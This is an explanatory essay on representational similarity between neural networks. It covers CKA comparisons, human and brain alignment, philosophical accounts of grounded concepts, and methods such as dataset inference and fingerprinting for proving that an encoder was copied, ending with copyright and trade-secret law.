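Shuffling shows whether two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but researchers need a baseline of untrained networks to tell whether the networks learned to do so. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then repeated the comparison with random weights. The untrained models scored higher on both measures, with an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained models, and a neighbour overlap of 0.592, against 0.435.

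These models had learned nothing, so the similarity must come from the inputs and the transformer architecture. The problems came from four tests with different formats, and even a model with random weights may map prompts of similar format and length to similar vectors. With only 800 inputs and vectors of well over 1,000 coordinates, chance may also have raised CKA, but it can't explain the neighbour overlap, which would be only about 0.006 by chance.

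Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar. This is less certain than they suggest, because the trained models score between 0.83 and 0.90 elsewhere in the paper, where they divide the same problems by difficulty. The result probably depends on which layers they average. The experiment does show that a high raw score, even one well above chance, is poor evidence that two models have learned the same things.

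They also found that similar representations don't imply similar reasoning. Models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a correct answer became detectable and 0.274 in the layers after. Different models may therefore represent a question similarly and still reach different answers.

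### Why neighbours might match when distances don't

Bangachev and colleagues explain shared neighbours by assuming that networks encode the same attributes with different strengths. In their model, a network's vector for an input x is

f(x) = A(z ∘ m) + η.

The list z records which attributes x has and is the same for every network. Each network has its own strengths m, directions A and errors η. The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

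Suppose a heron shares "bird" and "water" with a duck, but only "water" with a boat. If every attribute has strength 1 and its own perpendicular direction, the heron's dot product is 2 with the duck and 1 with the boat. If another network gives "water" a strength of 2, the dot products are 5 and 4, so the duck is still the better match, but by a smaller ratio.

Two experiments support this account. Sparse autoencoder activations were often more alike across models than the original vectors were, as expected if the autoencoder recovers shared attributes. The representations in language models and text encoders were also more alike for common words than for rare ones, which fits the idea that errors shrink with more training data. But a sparse autoencoder might make activations more alike just by removing noise, and neither experiment shows that people would recognise the attributes.

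Shi and colleagues prove that a difference in objective can have a similar effect. They analyse two contrastive learners in a simplified model with a finite set of inputs. One minimises SimCLR's kind of loss, and the other minimises a different contrastive loss. Given enough data, the first learner recovers the true squared distances D, and the second recovers

2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))),

where t is the first learner's temperature. If t is 0.5, the squared distances 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so the learners agree on every neighbour, but the largest value is now only 2.2 times the smallest instead of 4 times.

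In simulations of this model, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the exact order of distances among eight inputs after about 17 billion examples. The prediction failed in real networks trained on 500,000 small synthetic images, where all 64 pairs disagreed about neighbours. Stretching the distances explained only about 15% of the difference that remained after a linear adjustment. In pretrained vision and language models, stretching explained about 0.1% of the total mismatch. The theorem shows that supervision signals can change geometry without changing neighbours, but this doesn't seem to be the main way real models differ.

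### People's judgements of similarity

Researchers can compare a network with people by asking people which things seem alike, since people have no vectors to compare. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that belongs least. Researchers get the network's choice by finding the two pictures with the most similar vectors and rejecting the third. Random guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time. The test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to name the property that makes two pictures alike.

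In a 2023 paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used such judgements and found that a network's training data and objective affected how well it matched people's judgements far more than its size or architecture did. In *Nature* in 2025, they reported that image models do not capture parts of the hierarchy in human concepts, such as the broad distinction between living and non-living things. They trained a model to imitate people's choices and used it to adjust other image models, which then matched people's judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar images.

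These judgements are a form of supervision. Each one carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, little more than a preference does. The improvement shows that people can give a network a more human arrangement of concepts, but not that networks would reach it on their own.

### Brain recordings

With brain scans, researchers can compare a person with a model without depending on what the person chooses to report. In most studies, they show both the same text or pictures, then fit a linear map from the model's vectors to the person's brain activity. The model's brain score measures how well this map predicts new activity. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

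The review finds support for the idea that larger and better models match the brain more closely, but its evidence is mixed. In one of the studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed, which suggests that longer vectors make brain activity easier to fit, whatever they encode. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might hear, already matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

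Feedback has an uncertain effect here too. In one comparison of 25 models, instruction tuning raised the match by an average of 6%. But Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of the same size.

For images, *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared features with voxels, small regions of the brain. Eight people had viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner. For each voxel, the researchers found the sparse autoencoder latent whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's. They also trained a separate predictor of brain activity on each model. The table gives the average cosine similarity for both methods, using transformers of similar size.

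| Image encoder | What it learned from | Best single latent | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 0.233 | 0.275 |
| Masked autoencoder | hidden patches | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| DINOv2 | self-distillation | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| Standard transformer | ImageNet classes | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| SAM | object outlines | 0.198 | 0.242 |

When compared by single latents, the two self-supervised encoders were closer to the brain than the one trained on class labels in all eight people. When compared using the trained predictor, the masked autoencoder dropped to last. Its latents may resemble individual voxels but lack other information that the predictor can use. CLIP came first on both measures, but it also learned from a far larger and more varied collection of images than ImageNet. Mao and colleagues therefore provide little evidence that any of these objectives makes a network more like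 a brain.

### Objective, data and architecture

No study here measures how much of the similarity between networks comes from the objective and how much from the data. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons that change one and keep the other fixed. SimCLR and a supervised network trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs were interchangeable in the stitching test, so their different objectives can't have made much difference to the information their layers share. Differences in objective have a greater effect on the last layers and on how strongly a network represents each feature.

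Changing the data can also make little difference. Orhan and Lake's DINO model scored the same whether it was trained on one child's video or on a random tenth of ImageNet, and Asano and colleagues trained useful early layers on a single photograph. These experiments measured accuracy, though, and two networks can be equally accurate with different features. Usama and Chang cite a study by Zeyu Li and colleagues which found that sharing training data and sharing tasks both make models more alike. Bangachev and colleagues cite other work in which models with the same kind of objective were more alike.

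For image networks trained on the same photographs, shared data and architecture probably explain more of the match than the objective does, except in the last layers. Vision and language models are a harder test because they share much less. Their agreement is above chance but small, with a median overlap of 0.091 among 256 images in Shi and colleagues' experiment. People also influence that figure by choosing what the captions mention. Someone who describes a photograph of a heron will probably mention the bird but not the pattern of ripples around its legs. A vision model that groups pictures by their ripples would therefore score badly, even if it had found a real regularity.

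## Who owns a learned concept

A network's concept of "heron" may belong to the network, or it may only reflect the concepts of the people who labelled, photographed or wrote about herons. Philosophers have worked on versions of this question for decades. A developer who spent millions training an encoder has a more practical question, whether a competitor has copied it. The two questions have independent answers, because a network could take every concept from its annotators and still be provably one company's work.

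### Words defined by other words

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how a system's symbols can mean something to the system, not only to the people who interpret them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. Code-breakers sometimes manage something similar, but they already know a language and the world it describes. Harnad adds in a footnote that even all of Chinese literature wouldn't help the first-language learner.

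His proposed solution starts with the senses. A network receives images along with feedback about their names, and learns which features separate horses from anything it might confuse with them. This connects the name "horse" to horses without anyone having to interpret the name. If the system learns "stripes" in the same way, it can define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise the first one it sees.

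Harnad calls a set of category detectors on its own "an inert taxonomy". In his account, the category names acquire meaning only when the system can combine them into statements and can also discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. A concept learned from labels can still be the system's own, since Harnad's example of grounding depends on labels.

### Meaning acquired through learning

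The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed another test in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains it in terms of indicators, which are states that occur only when something else does, as smoke occurs only when there is fire. An indicator represents something when its function is to indicate that thing. The metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature, but only because a designer gave it that function.

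Learning can give a state a function that no designer assigned. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on. Some state in its brain already indicates that the light is on, and training connects that state to pressing the bar because of what it indicates. The state now has the function of indicating that the light is on, so for Dretske it is a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

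The content of a state must also affect what the system does. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, points out that a picture of a black horse can cover a hole in a wall, but a picture of a white cow would cover it just as well. The networks that encoded an irrelevant letter "c" probably don't meet this requirement.

### Three systems compared

A classifier trained on labelled photographs of herons fits Harnad's account of grounding well, although it can't combine its names into statements. Dretske credits the rat with a representation of its own even though an experimenter decided when it would get food. So on his account, the fact that people chose the classifier's correct answers doesn't by itself make its states more like the thermostat's than the rat's.

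It is harder to say what the classifier's state represents. Stich objects that the rat's state indicates the light, the switch that turns it on, and the fact that pressing the bar will produce food. Dretske's theory doesn't determine which of these the state has the function of indicating. Likewise, if annotators labelled some egrets as herons, the classifier's state might represent herons, herons and egrets, or whatever annotators call a heron. If the classifier later calls an egret a heron, whether that is a mistake depends on which of these its state represents.

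Dretske's strict definition of indication is a further problem for all three systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state indicates herons only if, under the relevant background conditions, the probability of a heron given that state is one. A network that makes mistakes during training doesn't meet this standard unless the background conditions exclude those cases. Dretske hints at a looser version in his writings but doesn't develop it.

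A self-supervised image encoder has a better claim to its categories, because it didn't get them from labels. It can judge how alike two inputs are, which Harnad calls discrimination. It has no names for its groups, so it has no symbols to ground, and Harnad says a network escapes the grounding problem as long as it isn't meant to be a symbol system. On Dretske's account, training gives the encoder's states a job, such as matching two crops of one photograph, and no annotator says what they should indicate. But these states only affect other numbers, which barely counts as behaviour. They would control more if a robot used them to steer around birds.

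A language model trained only on text is most like the person with the dictionary. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats the argument that text is ungrounded, like other symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, however, that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He exempted neural networks, but the ones he had in mind receive images. His exemption may not extend to a language model, which is a neural network but receives words, whose forms are arbitrary.

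Dretske's account is more permissive, because a state that responds to passages about herons may also carry information about herons themselves. The difficulty is explaining why the state would represent the birds and not just the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to swim towards water with little oxygen. The magnets might represent the lack of oxygen, or only the direction of the local magnetic field.

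In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature represents a distant thing, rather than the nearer signals of it, if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then no fixed list of signals can take its place. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. For a language model whose weights stay fixed after training, the same problem arises as soon as training ends. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for a state to have content, but still required it for that content to explain behaviour.

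### Human categories in unlabelled data

People may have shaped both the encoder and the language model more than the absence of labels suggests. They wrote the text and selected the photographs, often by category. This is a good reason to doubt that such systems discovered "heron" independently, but a weaker reason to doubt that they have the concept. A child who learns the word from a parent has the concept too, even though she didn't invent it.

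Neither Harnad nor Dretske requires a system to originate its own concepts. Both ask how an internal state is connected to the world, and Dretske also asks what the state does. A more useful sign of independence might be whether a system can depart from its training labels. Yang and colleagues' network did so for a while when its labels were partly random, although people had collected its photographs by class.

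### Testing for a copied encoder

A company can make a derivative of someone else's model by modifying its published weights. It can also train a new model to reproduce the outputs of a model it can only query. Developers have three main ways of proving that either has happened.

Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, use the original developer's private training images as evidence. An encoder treats images from its training set slightly differently from new ones. The difference is tiny for one image but measurable over thousands, and a copy inherits it. A neutral arbitrator with access to the images and the suspect encoder then runs the following test:

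1. Split the private images into two sets, A and B, and collect new images, N, from the same source.
2. Compute the suspect encoder's vectors for A and fit a density model to them, which describes where such vectors tend to lie.
3. Use the density model to compute the average log-likelihood of the vectors for B and for N. Call these averages u_B and u_N.
4. Conclude that the encoder is a copy if u_B is significantly higher than u_N (p < 0.05). Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

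The test flagged all 12 copies in the main experiment, and nine more whose outputs the researchers had disguised, for instance by reordering the coordinates. It flagged none of the six independent encoders, though one came close, with a p-value of 0.075. Six cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, because a test that wrongly flagged 39% of independent encoders would still flag none of six about 5% of the time.

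The test was much less sensitive to weaker copies. Of 36 copies of one ImageNet encoder, made with varying numbers of queries, only 14 had a p-value below 0.05, including the four made with the most queries. But the results were erratic. In one group, the test detected two copies and missed two others that resembled the original more closely.

A positive result also doesn't prove that an encoder was derived from the original, because one trained directly on the same images should show the same trace. The test is therefore most convincing when the images are private. B and N must also come from the same source, or an unrelated encoder could test positive. For one collection, the researchers had to merge the official training and test images and divide them again at random to meet this condition.

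Training without labels makes this kind of proof harder. The earlier version of the test, for classifiers, measured how far each image was from the boundaries between classes. Self-supervised encoders have no such boundaries. They also overfit less, so their training data leaves a fainter trace.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a secret response that the developer trains into a model, such as an unusual output for a particular image. Its main advantage is that an unrelated model is unlikely to respond the same way. If the secret were 20 arbitrary yes-or-no answers, a model that answered each at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching them all. But Dziedzic and colleagues point out that others have repeatedly removed watermarks without much damage to the model, and that adding one to a finished encoder requires retraining it.

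Fingerprints use properties a model already has. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two language models the same 200 prompts and computes the CKA similarity of their vectors. Models derived from Meta's open model Llama-2-7B had an average similarity to it of 0.96, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. One derivative still scored 0.996 after further training on 700 billion tokens. Two models with the same architecture as Llama-2-7B but different training data scored low, so architecture alone didn't produce a match.

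Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for these comparisons, and a safe threshold is hard to choose. One model merged from three others scored 0.9996 with one source but only 0.67 and 0.62 with the other two. Usama and Chang's 14 language models averaged 0.612 on a different set of questions. A threshold low enough to catch every source of a merged model could therefore also flag models that merely resemble each other.

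*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) later reran the method on 34 models and got weaker results. When the candidates for each suspect were ranked by similarity, the correct one came first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. A randomly chosen related pair had a 95–97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one (an AUC of 0.95–0.97). The method is therefore useful for finding suspects, but treating the top-ranked candidate as the source would have been wrong in about a third of cases.

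### When independent encoders look alike

Similarity is weak evidence of copying if independent models converge on similar representations. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often copies reach a given score than independent models do. For example, when Dziedzic and colleagues scored how much information encoders shared with one original, two independent encoders reached 0.90, while the copies scored 0.94–0.96. They suggest that approximations in the score caused the small gap.

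Even a good test can mislead when copies are rare. Suppose one copy exists among 200 unrelated encoders, and a test detects 95% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags an average of 0.95 copies and 2 innocent encoders, so the probability that a flagged encoder is a copy is

0.95 / (0.95 + 200 × 0.01) = 0.95 / 2.95 ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. If convergence raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, the probability would fall to about 5%.

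A second test with the same error rates would raise the figure from 32% to 98% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two measures of similarity probably wouldn't have independent errors, because an encoder that resembles the original through convergence could produce a false match on both. Other evidence, such as records showing that a suspect had access to the original, would also help by narrowing the set of suspects before testing.

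The best evidence of copying is a shared detail that independent training is unlikely to reproduce. Two independently trained encoders may both have a direction for herons because herons are common in photographs, but they are much less likely to share a watermark or traces of one company's private images. They are also unlikely to have their units in the same order, since that order is arbitrary. When Dziedzic and colleagues compared vectors coordinate by coordinate, independent encoders had an average similarity of less than 0.01, while copies scored between 0.39 and 0.95. But reordering a copy's coordinates reduced its score to almost zero, so a low score doesn't rule out copying.

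### Copyright and trade secrets

The law doesn't treat a learned concept as separate property. Copyright protects expression, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a United States appeals court confirmed that a work must have a human author to qualify. The case concerned a picture, but the same rule makes it doubtful that anyone can claim copyright in a model's weights, because a training program computes them.

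Two European rulings from November 2025 address the different question of whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's work. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store the training photographs. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a court in Munich held that a language model did contain copies of song lyrics it had memorised. Both rulings were open to appeal. They depended on what the model had retained, not on whether its training used labels.

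Trade secret law fits weights better. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. Weights on a company's own servers can qualify, but developers who publish their weights lose this protection and have to rely on licences. Deriving a secret independently is not improper under the Act, so a competitor whose encoder learned the same features on its own has not violated it, however similar the two encoders are.

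The Act does not distinguish between labelled and unlabelled training. A private set of labels could itself be a trade secret, as could a private collection of unlabelled images.
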